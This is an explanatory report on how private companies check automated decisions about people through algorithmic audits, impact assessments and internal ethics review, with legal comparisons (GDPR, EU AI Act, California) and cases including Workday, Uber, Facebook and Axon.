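# Algorithmic audits, impact assessments and internal ethics review of automated decisions by private companies

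## What the checks are and which decisions they cover

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data. Companies use such systems for many decisions about people, such as whom to interview, lend to or insure, which tenant to accept, and whose post to remove. Three checks are meant to keep these decisions from violating people's rights. An impact assessment is a documented forecast of the harm a system may do, made before the system is used. In an internal ethics review, staff or an advisory board judge whether the company should build or use the system at all. An algorithmic audit examines the system against a stated standard and ends in a reported finding. Some companies run these checks by choice, others because a law or a regulator requires them to.

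### Three decisions and the rights they touch

Workday, a US company, sells recruitment software. One feature compares a résumé with a job posting, and another measures how well an application fits the vacancy. An applicant who sued the company in California says the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In Mobley v. Workday, more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim, and the plaintiffs also allege discrimination by race, sex and disability. Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (filings quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The claims remain unproven. The hearing on whether the case may proceed as a class action is scheduled for March 2027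 (BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, then ruled that the explanation must let a person understand which of their data the system used, and how, well enough to challenge the result (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

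Uber closed some drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a good deal of income, and nobody at Uber heard their side, according to WageIndicator's case summary *Uber / Drivers*. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human review was only symbolic, and in October 2023 Uber incurred €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

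The job applicant's complaint concerns equal treatment. The phone customer's case concerns data protection, and the drivers' case concerns both data protection and their livelihood. If the closed account had belonged to someone who used a social network to publish, the closure would have limited their expression. All of these people also have an interest in a fair chance to contest the decision, which is of little use if they don't know what the system relied on.

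The cases also differ in who built the system and who used it. Workday and Dun & Bradstreet are developers, while the employers and the phone operator are deployers, meaning companies that use a system to make decisions about people. Uber filled both roles, using its own system on its drivers. When the developer and deployer are different companies, a check on one may not cover the other's part.

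### Telling the checks apart

An impact assessment describes whom a system may harm, how, and what the company will do about it. Because the system is not yet in use, the evidence consists of design documents, plans for the data and the views of people who know the setting, sometimes including people the system would affect. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them* explains that the EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies that organise work through an app to involve workers' representatives in their data-protection impact assessments.

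An ethics review relies more on argument than on measurement. A panel reads a project team's proposal, asks questions and gives its view. This can take more than one meeting. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) quotes an account of a video-surveillance project whose team took the ethics board's questions away between meetings. Some questions remained open after the board's final meeting and carried over into later projects.

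In an audit, somebody inspects or measures the system itself and compares the result with an expectation. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the examiner must be operationally distinct from the team that built the system, although both may work for the same company. An engineer's tests of her own model are useful quality control but don't count as an audit.

| | Impact assessment | Internal ethics review | Algorithmic audit |
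|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before use | At the proposal, often again during development | Usually once there is a working system to test |
| Who | The company's staff, sometimes with affected people | A staff panel or advisory board | Company staff, a hired firm or an outsider |
| Evidence | Plans, documents, consultation | The team's proposal and its answers | Test results, records, code |
| Who sees the result | The company, sometimes a regulator | The project team and managers | The client, a regulator or the public, depending on the auditor |

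Timing is the least reliable of these differences. Birhane and colleagues include audits done before release, during a staged release and after wide adoption. The best-known procedure for internal audits, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others published in 2020, takes place before deployment. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises its five stages as scoping, mapping, collecting documents and other artefacts, testing, and reflection. The testing stage makes it an audit, because staff then check how the system behaves instead of predicting it.

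Readers also can't rely on a document's label. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that laws and policies that call for an "audit" may mean only a self-assessment. Facebook's work on Myanmar has been called both an audit and an impact assessment. Birhane and colleagues list a report by the consultancy BSR on the company's human rights impact there among corporate audits. The German Marshall Fund describes a human rights impact assessment, though it concerned Facebook's part in a genocide that had already taken place. Readers can judge such a document better by its date, standard and tests than by its title.

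### Who carries out an audit

In an internal audit, the company's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the company hires a firm, and in an outside audit, the auditor is someone the company neither hires nor controls, such as a journalist, a university researcher or a campaign group. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence more finely. The least independent reviewer is a team reviewing itself, followed by a second team under the same managers, and then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The most independent auditor is appointed and paid by another party and has enforceable rights of access. In most third-party algorithmic audits today, the audited company pays the auditor.

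Terms for auditors vary between sources. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor who has a contract with the audited company "internal". This includes the firms that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to hire and describes as independent.

Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to information. Company staff can read the design documents and question the engineers. An outside auditor chooses what to audit and answers to no client, but without a formal connection to the company, they struggle to get the information needed for a thorough investigation and may face retaliation after publishing. A commissioned auditor can get access through a contract, which also determines what they will examine.

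### What an audit needs

Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, name four conditions that make an audit workable: an object to examine, a way to observe it, a standard to compare it with, and an actor who must answer for the result.

It can be hard to decide what an audit should examine. Workday told the court that two different companies had built the three features in dispute, that the features had different training data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. An auditor could examine the developer's model, one employer's settings, or the whole path from application to job offer, and could reach a different finding each time. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts a similar dispute over face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, ran Amazon's product on members of Congress and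 got 28 false matches with police mugshots. The group had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that it should have used the 99% the company recommended for public safety work. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing a system under the conditions of actual use. That must be the correct approach for a check on people's rights, since a recommended threshold protects nobody if customers leave the default in place.

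Observation means the auditor can relate the system's inputs to its outputs. Access ranges from inputs and outputs alone (black-box access) to the code and other internal workings (white-box access). Even black-box access requires records. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age claim, and a rejected applicant cannot tell from the rejection whether the AI scored them.

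A standard can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Even an exact standard can cover too little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites research on New York City's law on hiring tools, according to which an audit might meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely. A standard that the company sets for itself is even weaker. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires an outside assessment when it settles privacy cases, and the assessor checks the company against the company's own goals. The German Marshall Fund notes that Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several court rulings had gone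 against it.

Someone then has to answer for the finding. Kun describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a regulator, a manager or the electorate. The forum can demand information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction, and in Kun's view there is no accountability without the sanction. Split responsibility makes this harder. Workday says the employers are responsible, and an employer can as easily say Workday is. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh whose valid certificates, medical reports and other records had not worked at a second institution, and found that both institutions had often followed their own rules correctly. These cases come from citizen services and concern paperwork more than algorithms, but the same thing could plausibly happen in hiring if one audit clears the vendor, another clears the employer, and the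 harm arises in the handover between them. Findings also go out of date, because a developer can update or reconfigure the system a week after the audit.

### From housing tests to platform laws

The audit in this sense owes more to the study of racial discrimination than to accountancy. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations and researchers worked together to survey race relations. No statute yet protected civil rights, so these groups depended on persuasion and needed evidence of how often discrimination occurred. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits with community groups and local researchers. Testers of different races, matched in other respects as closely as the organisers could manage, looked for homes. The differences in their treatment showed how widespread discrimination against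 Black tenants and buyers was.

Researchers later replaced many of the testers with written applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four systematically varied résumés each, and Black applicants received markedly fewer callbacks than equally qualified white ones. This design isolates a cause because the researcher controls what differs between applicants, but it covers only part of the hiring process. A later analysis included more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 covered job offers, and found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

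Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues applied the method to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Their opening example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight-reservation system. Airline staff had arranged its search results to favour the airline's own flights. The airline's president defended the practice before Congress, and in 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their sorting criteria on request. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, since even an expert cannot tell from the code alone what a complicated system will do with real data. They proposed instead to test platforms with real or simulated users, much as the housing researchers had tested landlords.

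The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was, and no individual landlord mattered much to the result. With a search engine, however, there may be only one company worth auditing, and it will know that the finding is about itself. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected organised corporate opposition, especially from companies that had done wrong.

Companies meanwhile developed their own procedures, among them the internal audit described by Raji and others, and legislators began to make checks compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of AI hiring tools. The DSA requires independent audits of very large platforms, but the platform hires the auditor, whereas the testers of the 1970s worked with a government department and community groups. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, bears directly on cases like that of the Uber drivers. According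 to the National Law Review, it requires that a human make any decision to close a worker's account and that platforms evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years. EU member states were given until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*.

### The company's hold on the check

In most of these arrangements the company holds the data, pays for the check and decides what to do about the results. Platforms choose the auditors who check them under European law, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) observes that these auditors work from documentation and benchmarks the platforms provide. Birhane and colleagues judged that audits by the consultancies they examined mainly serve the client, for instance by protecting its reputation. One law firm in their survey markets much of its work as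 "privileged and confidential", so outsiders cannot tell what its audits found or changed. To make auditors more independent of their clients, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns developers of the most advanced AI models, recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Audit-washing is the use of a weak audit to make a system look sound. Outside auditors are less exposed to this risk, and some have prompted companies to change products without being under contract to them. Birhane and colleagues credit Gender Shades, an academic audit of commercial facial analysis, with improving deployed systems. But outside auditors have to work around the company's control of the data, and they can only publish their findings and hope that someone with power over the company takes notice.

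A company that pays for an audit can still receive a critical report. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. It covered the company's policies in general, including those on hate speech, voter suppression and advertising. The auditors, led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, published an 89-page report in July 2020. They called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and described some of its decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. The German Marshall Fund credits them with the necessary independence. Facebook did not have to act on the report, however. Rashad Robinson, who led the civil rights group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle" unless the company chose to act on them. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised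 to adopt more of the proposals but said the company would not make every change the auditors had called for.

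## Writing an impact assessment before a system is used

The company that wants to use a system usually writes the impact assessment itself, while it can still easily change the design or drop the project. Private companies mainly face three kinds of legally required assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act, a 2024 EU law with special duties for systems it classes as high-risk, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. California's privacy regulations have required a risk assessment since January 2026. The contents overlap enough that a company can use one procedure for all three.

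A hypothetical letting company manages 9,000 flats and receives 12,000 applications a year. It wants to buy a tenant-screening tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 using the application form, six months of bank transactions and court records of rent disputes. The company plans to refuse anyone who scores below 50, with no further review.

### Checking the duty and describing the system

The letting company first checks whether the law requires an assessment. Under the GDPR, it must assess any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Article 35 lists some of these uses, including systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a home because of a score fits that description. National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases.

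In California, the triggers for an assessment include selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for a significant decision about a consumer, such as one about housing (Wilson, 2025, *Clarifying CCPA Requirements*). But the regulations' definition of automated technology excludes a tool if a person who understands its score weighs it with other information and has the authority to decide differently. A company that relies on this exception needs evidence that its review is more than the symbolic kind the court found at Uber.

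A business must also determine whether California's privacy law applies to it, which Workplace Privacy Report's *Understanding CCPA's New Risk Assessment Requirements* (2025) treats as the first question. Many small landlords fall below the law's size limits. The law also exempts some activity already regulated by federal credit-reporting law, which can include tenant-screening reports. A company that concludes it doesn't need an assessment should record its reasons and the date, because a regulator may ask for them years later.

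The company next describes what data goes into the system, where it comes from, what comes out and what the company does with it. The purpose has to be specific enough to test, such as "predicting which applicants will fall two months behind with the rent in their first year" rather than "better letting decisions". The GDPR also requires the company to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so it should compare the tool with simpler methods, such as checking the rent against the applicant's income and asking the last landlord for a reference.

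A good description also includes the number of people the system will affect. Suppose 480 of the 12,000 applicants (4%) would fall seriously behind with the rent. The tool gives a low score to 336 of them (70%) and to 1,152 of the 11,520 who would have paid (10%). The company would refuse 1,488 applicants a year, and more than three-quarters of them would have been reliable tenants. The developer could still truthfully advertise the tool as right about 89% of applicants, even though accepting everyone would be right about 96% of them.

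The developer has much of this information. California's regulations require a business that supplies such technology to give its customers the facts they need for their own assessments, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. If the developer can't supply an error rate, the letting company should record that it is missing and test the tool on old applications. This test will be limited because the company will know the payment history only of the applicants it accepted.

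### People and harms

The tool affects the partners and children who would live in the flat, as well as the applicants who fill in the form. Some applicants share a name with somebody in the court records. Recent immigrants have short bank histories, freelancers have irregular pay, and disabled people may receive part of their income as benefits. Each group could fare badly for a different reason, so the assessment should consider each one separately.

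The GDPR requires the company to seek the views of these people or their representatives "where appropriate". Nahmias and Perel (2021), in *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI*, point out that the company may take its commercial secrets into account when doing so. California's regulations require employees whose work involves the processing to take part, but let the company decide whether to consult outsiders. The letting company might show a draft list of harms and a sample refusal letter to a tenants' union, a debt-advice charity and its own letting agents. A debt adviser may know, for example, that landlords often withdraw claims after filing them, and that withdrawn claims can stay in the records. The assessment should record what each group said, what the company changed as a result, and why it rejected any other suggestions.

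Then the company lists the harms, with the likelihood and severity of each. Privacy teams tend to think first of leaks and excessive data collection, but an applicant may care more about discrimination, losing a home or having no way to object. Many companies rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This helps sort a long list, but it gives the same score to a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe, so the reasons behind each rating matter more than the product. The table shows two entries for the same risk.

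| | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Data may be inaccurate | The tool attaches another person's court record to an applicant, and the company refuses the applicant |
| People | Applicants | Any applicant, but especially people with common surnames, which may affect some ethnic minorities more |
| Likelihood | Low | 9 wrong records in a trial on 400 old applications, or about 270 a year |
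| Severity | Medium | High: the applicant loses the flat, can't get it back once someone else moves in, and may meet the same error at other landlords |
| Safeguard | Staff training; the developer has robust quality controls | The tool must match full name, date of birth and a past address. An agent checks every match. The applicant sees the record and has three working days to dispute it while the company holds the flat |
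| Remaining risk | Acceptable | 1 wrong record when the company repeated the trial, or about 30 a year before the agent's check |
| Responsible | The business | The head of lettings, who suspends the use of court records after two wrong refusals in a quarter |

The estimate in the strong entry is rough. It is based on 9 errors in 400 files, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 500 a year. The estimate is still far more useful than "low", because somebody can later compare it with what happened.

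Some harms are hard to estimate without sensitive data. To find out whether the tool gives lower scores to an ethnic minority, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The provision does not require them to look for bias, and it applies only when using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The company must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected.

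### Safeguards, the decision and the signature

Removing the cause of a harm is generally better than catching errors afterwards. The letting company could leave out the court records or require a stricter match. It could then have an agent check the remaining matches, and let applicants appeal errors the agent misses. Article 27 requires a description of human oversight and of what the company will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. Each safeguard also needs a person responsible for it, a start date and some test of whether it works, since an agent who has two minutes per file and a target for filling empty flats is unlikely to overrule many scores.

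After choosing safeguards, the company rates the harms again and decides whether to proceed, proceed on conditions, redesign the system or abandon it. The invented company might drop automatic refusals and use the tool without court records for six months. If a high risk remains and the company still wants to proceed, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply, and may take six more in complex cases. Under California's privacy statute, the goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh its benefits, including those to the business and the public.

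The person who signs the assessment should have the power to stop the project. According to Workplace Privacy Report, the California rules require the assessment to name the people who supplied information, except lawyers, and to give the names and positions of those who reviewed and approved it. The GDPR requires a company that has a data protection officer to seek that officer's advice. The officer doesn't make the decision, so the file should show the advice separately, along with management's reasons if it didn't follow it.

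An assessment covers the system as the company described it. If the letting company later raises the cut-off from 50 to 60, it may refuse hundreds more people a year. A new data source, a new version of the model or a new group of applicants can have similar effects. The company should list such changes in the assessment and review each one before it takes effect.

### The three laws compared

| | GDPR Article 35 | AI Act Article 27 | California's risk assessment |
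|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of personal data likely to create a high risk to people's rights | First use of a high-risk system by certain deployers | Use of personal information that presents a significant risk to privacy, including automated significant decisions |
| Required content | The processing and its purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks to people; safeguards | The process in which the company will use the system; how long and how often; affected groups; specific harms; human oversight; the response if harm occurs | A specific purpose; categories of data; how the processing works, including a system's logic and output; benefits; negative effects; safeguards; contributors and approvers |
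| Who receives it | The regulator, if a high risk remains or if it asks | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results in a completed questionnaire | The regulator receives information about the assessments every year in which the company does or updates one, and the full report on demand |
| Publication | No duty | No duty for private deployers | No duty |
| Repeat | When the risk changes | When any element goes out of date | At least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change |

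A company can reuse work from one assessment in another. A GDPR assessment is acceptable in California if it contains the required information or the business adds what is missing, according to Workplace Privacy Report. But the GDPR and Californian assessments start from the use of personal data, while Article 27 starts from the use of an AI system and covers any fundamental right. A company that copies its data protection assessment into all three may therefore cover bank data in detail but barely address the risk that someone loses their home.

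### Which private companies Article 27 covers

The duty in the European Commission's *Article 27* applies to deployers, but to far fewer private ones than its title suggests. A private company that provides a public service must carry out the assessment before using almost any system listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* notes an exception for safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. *Recital 96* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the European Commission, names education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas in which private companies may provide public services.

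Any company must also do an assessment before using a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Other private deployers do not have to do an assessment.

An ordinary employer that ranks job applicants therefore owes no Article 27 assessment, although recruitment software is on the high-risk list and the employer has other duties as a result. Most European customers of a company like Workday would be in this position. A private hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs with the same software seems to owe one, because the duty as worded depends on the service the deployer provides, regardless of what the system decides. Article 27 does not cover a car insurer or a social network that removes posts.

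The letting company probably falls under the credit-scoring provision, since its tool judges whether people will pay. If the tool only checked references, even a housing association would probably have no duty under Article 27, because that use isn't in Annex III. A company that provides a public service has this duty only if the system it uses is high-risk.

### What changed in 2026

The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept the duty but changed how deployers may fulfil it. Under the original text, the fundamental rights assessment was to complement a data protection assessment that already covered some of the same matters. The new Article 27(4) lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. The Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire that allows these references, possibly with an automated tool.

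The bigger change is that the obligations for Annex III systems, including Article 27, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. No private deployer has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet, but a bank that plans to buy a new credit-scoring system for 2028 has good reason to start one.

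For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, the Act's rules apply to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this to later units of the same type and model, provided that at least one unit was lawfully on the EU market or in use before the date. On that reading, the letting company could start using a 2026 tool in 2028 without an Article 27 assessment if the developer hadn't significantly changed the design, but it would still have to do the GDPR assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

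Under the amendments, a national equality body can request an assessment from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the deployer if necessary. This provision does not give applicants the same right.

### What a California company must file

Section 7157(b) of the Californian regulation, whose opening words appear in myctrl.tools' *7157(b)*, requires a business to submit "risk assessment information" rather than the assessments themselves, although accounts of the rules disagree on this point. The information includes a contact, the period covered and the number of assessments conducted or updated, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The business must also indicate which categories of personal information the assessments involved. A member of its executive management must attest under penalty of perjury that it did the assessments, as LexBlog explains. The business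 keeps the reports unless the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, or the attorney general asks for them, in which case it has 30 days to hand them over.

The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft of the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Risk Assessment Regulations*, a fact sheet on the March 2024 draft, describes a duty to file abridged assessments and to send new or updated ones every year. The final rules dropped this duty. A hurried reader could also take the phrase "a summary of their risk assessment information" in the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) to mean a summary of the assessment itself.

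The first submissions, covering 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028. Companies must complete the assessment before starting any new processing, but they have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues. The letting company's filing would show that it had assessed an automated decision and what kinds of data were involved, but would contain nothing about the wrong court records. Consumers' separate rights to notice and to opt out of automated decisions begin in 2027. Colorado also passed a law requiring impact assessments but has repealed that requirement.

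### Objections to self-assessment

Under all three laws, the company itself describes the harms on which others may later judge it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argue that assessors construct "impacts" to stand in for the harm people live through, and that these may miss much of it. The letting company could count wrong court records and reduce them almost to zero, while its assessment leaves out a family refused by one landlord after another because of an accurate but misleading score.

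The required contents limit this freedom a little, because a company can't omit the affected groups or the safeguards. Metcalf and colleagues would keep assessments but have affected communities and outside experts help decide what to measure. None of the three laws guarantees applicants that role. The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", which leaves room to avoid it, California makes consulting outsiders optional, and the binding text of Article 27 doesn't require consultation.

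In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst draws on research into how organisations respond to the law. He expects compliance departments to reshape a legal duty around the company's own interests, such as avoiding liability. A company may prefer to describe the number of errors as "low", because an honest estimate of 270 wrong records a year could later help an applicant's lawyer. Nahmias and Perel are more hopeful. They think an internal, flexible review can turn a company's attention from compliance to solving problems, and may deter it from building systems that couldn't withstand public debate.

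Selbst also thinks companies should have to write impact assessments even if many do so half-heartedly, because regulators and the public can learn from them how companies build and choose their systems. This requires people outside the company to read the assessments. A regulator will learn little about tenant screening from California's annual filings unless it regularly asks for the full reports, and Nahmias and Perel criticise the GDPR for not requiring companies to publish their assessments.

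Nahmias and Perel's main objection is that they think forecasting works poorly for content moderation. The system keeps changing after launch, and so does the meaning of what people post. Facebook wrongly removed posts in which lesbian users described themselves with a reclaimed slur, because other posts used the same word as an attack. A review before launch can easily miss such uses. Removing a post also harms other users, who lose the chance to read it. Because each of them sees a personalised selection, they can't tell whether the platform removed a post or just didn't show it to them.

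Requiring companies to update their assessments partly addresses this objection, though California's three-year cycle is slow for a system that may change every month. Nahmias and Perel propose periodic assessments, a public comment procedure and compulsory publication, with external audits of removed content. The EU addresses the wider social effects separately, by requiring very large platforms to assess systemic risks. The objection applies less to the letting company, which can identify the people harmed by a wrongful refusal and can check whether a court record belonged to the applicant.

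Evidence on how well companies carry out these assessments is scarce, partly because they seldom have to publish the results, but there is some evidence from government. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares two US departments that planned to use radio-frequency chips in travel documents and had to write privacy impact assessments under the same statute. The Department of Homeland Security took the duty considerably more seriously than the State Department. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and a role in the department's decisions.

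## Running an ethics review inside the company

A company that sets up an internal ethics review is trying to create something like Homeland Security's privacy office. The company can have a committee read proposals, run a full audit before launch, or give the review to a single employee with "ethics" in their job title.

The main advantage of internal review is early access. Staff can inspect the training data and earlier versions of the model, and ask for a different design before changes become expensive. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies. Those who had joined a project at the idea stage said their suggestions could change its direction. Several recalled cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. An auditor who arrives after launch can also recommend removing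 the AI, but by then the company has paid for the system and customers may rely on it.

### The five-stage audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) introduced the five-stage procedure for internal audits. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The procedure borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors expect a paper record of each important decision, and the paper describes the audit work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Auditors judge systems against the company's own list of ethical principles.

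| Stage | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; the principles that apply; an ethical review of the intended use; a social impact assessment | The product team supplies the first two, and the auditors write the others |
| Mapping | A list of the people involved; a map of the system and how the company develops it; interview notes; a first list of possible failures | The auditors, with material from the engineers |
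| Collecting documents | A checklist; a model card, which describes a model's purpose and its performance for different groups; a datasheet, which describes where the data came from | The auditors write the checklist, the product team the rest |
| Testing | Test results; a chart that rates each ethical risk | The auditors |
| Reflection | A plan for reducing the risks; a final risk analysis; a design history file; a summary report | Auditors and engineers write the plan together, and the auditors write the report |

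Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy that has two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could hurt and what happened when others built something similar. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. An ethics board whose members include independent experts and people from marginalised groups should also read the proposal and record its views.

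In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the engineers, because a dataset that looked sensible to one team can cause problems in another team's part of the product. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. A false alarm from the child abuse tool may separate a family, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could exclude autistic people and others who smile differently, even though it seems harmless by comparison.

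Next the auditors check which documents exist. If the product team never wrote a model card, the auditors can make the team write one or write it themselves. According to the smile detector's datasheet, about 78% of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger, so the auditors know to check how the detector handles older faces.

The auditors then focus their tests on the failures that ranked highest in the earlier stages. They test the smile detector with images designed to cause errors. They run the child abuse tool on family profiles, varying details that correlate with race or income to see whether the score changes.

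At the end, they compare the results with the principles. The photo booth company might retrain the model on more varied faces, ask users for permission and leave the automatic trigger off by default. It could then launch. The consultancy may delay or cancel the child abuse tool.

The procedure doesn't determine which systems deserve a full audit or set a pass mark, so the company has to decide both. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups, and Ali and colleagues heard of engineers asking whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. The company should set the threshold before anyone runs the tests, because a team that already knows its score will argue for a threshold just below it.

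### Who can stop a launch

The auditors in this procedure present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team. Their findings can inform a decision to abandon the product, but Raji and colleagues give them no veto. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, product managers often held the real power, since they controlled the time and money for any extra testing. Teams frequently consulted the ethics staff only after the model was trained and the launch date was set.

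At a workshop that Rakova, Yang and colleagues held for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), several groups called for a veto that no other consideration could overrule. They wanted it available at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so their support is unsurprising, but they were right that a veto matters. Without one, a manager under deadline pressure can go ahead despite the reviewers' objections.

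Giving reviewers only an advisory role also has advantages. The product team knows the system best and has to deal with the consequences of the decision. If it fears a veto, it may bring its project to the reviewers late or play down the risks. A committee of five people can also be wrong about a product's benefits.

A company can combine the two by letting reviewers put a launch on hold and allowing only a named senior executive to lift the hold, with written reasons. Management still makes the business decision, but a court or regulator can later see who made it and why. This seems the least a company should accept for systems that make decisions about jobs or homes.

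### Staff committees and outside boards

A staff committee can see the code and hear about projects early, but its members depend on the company for their pay and promotion. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and can resign without losing their livelihood, but they know only what the company tells them, and the company can ignore them.

Google announced an outside AI ethics council on 26 March 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), and ended it on 4 April. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, the company had asked eight people to advise it on questions such as face recognition and biased algorithms. One declined within a week. Google staff petitioned against another, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and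 immigrants. The council collapsed over its membership before it could review a product, so the episode is poor evidence on whether such boards work.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, offers a better test of whether outside review can keep a feature off the market. Its AI ethics board consisted of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out for the time being.

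The board later spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers, according to The Markup (2023). In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, AI News reports. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop mass shootings, a use the board had never considered. Before the announcement, members had "pleaded with the company to pull back", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Nine of them resigned on 6 June, saying Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022) reports that the company halted the project the same day. Axon has since bought a maker of military drones.

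The vote had no visible effect on Smith, but the resignations and the publicity they brought led to a halt within hours. Because board members can resign only once, an outside board would have more lasting influence if its terms gave it the right to publish its advice while its members were still serving and required the company to reply.

### Reporting lines and publication

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies, most of whom were formally responsible for it. Many disagreed with their colleagues about where the job belonged, for example under a technical chief or under the chief executive or head lawyer.

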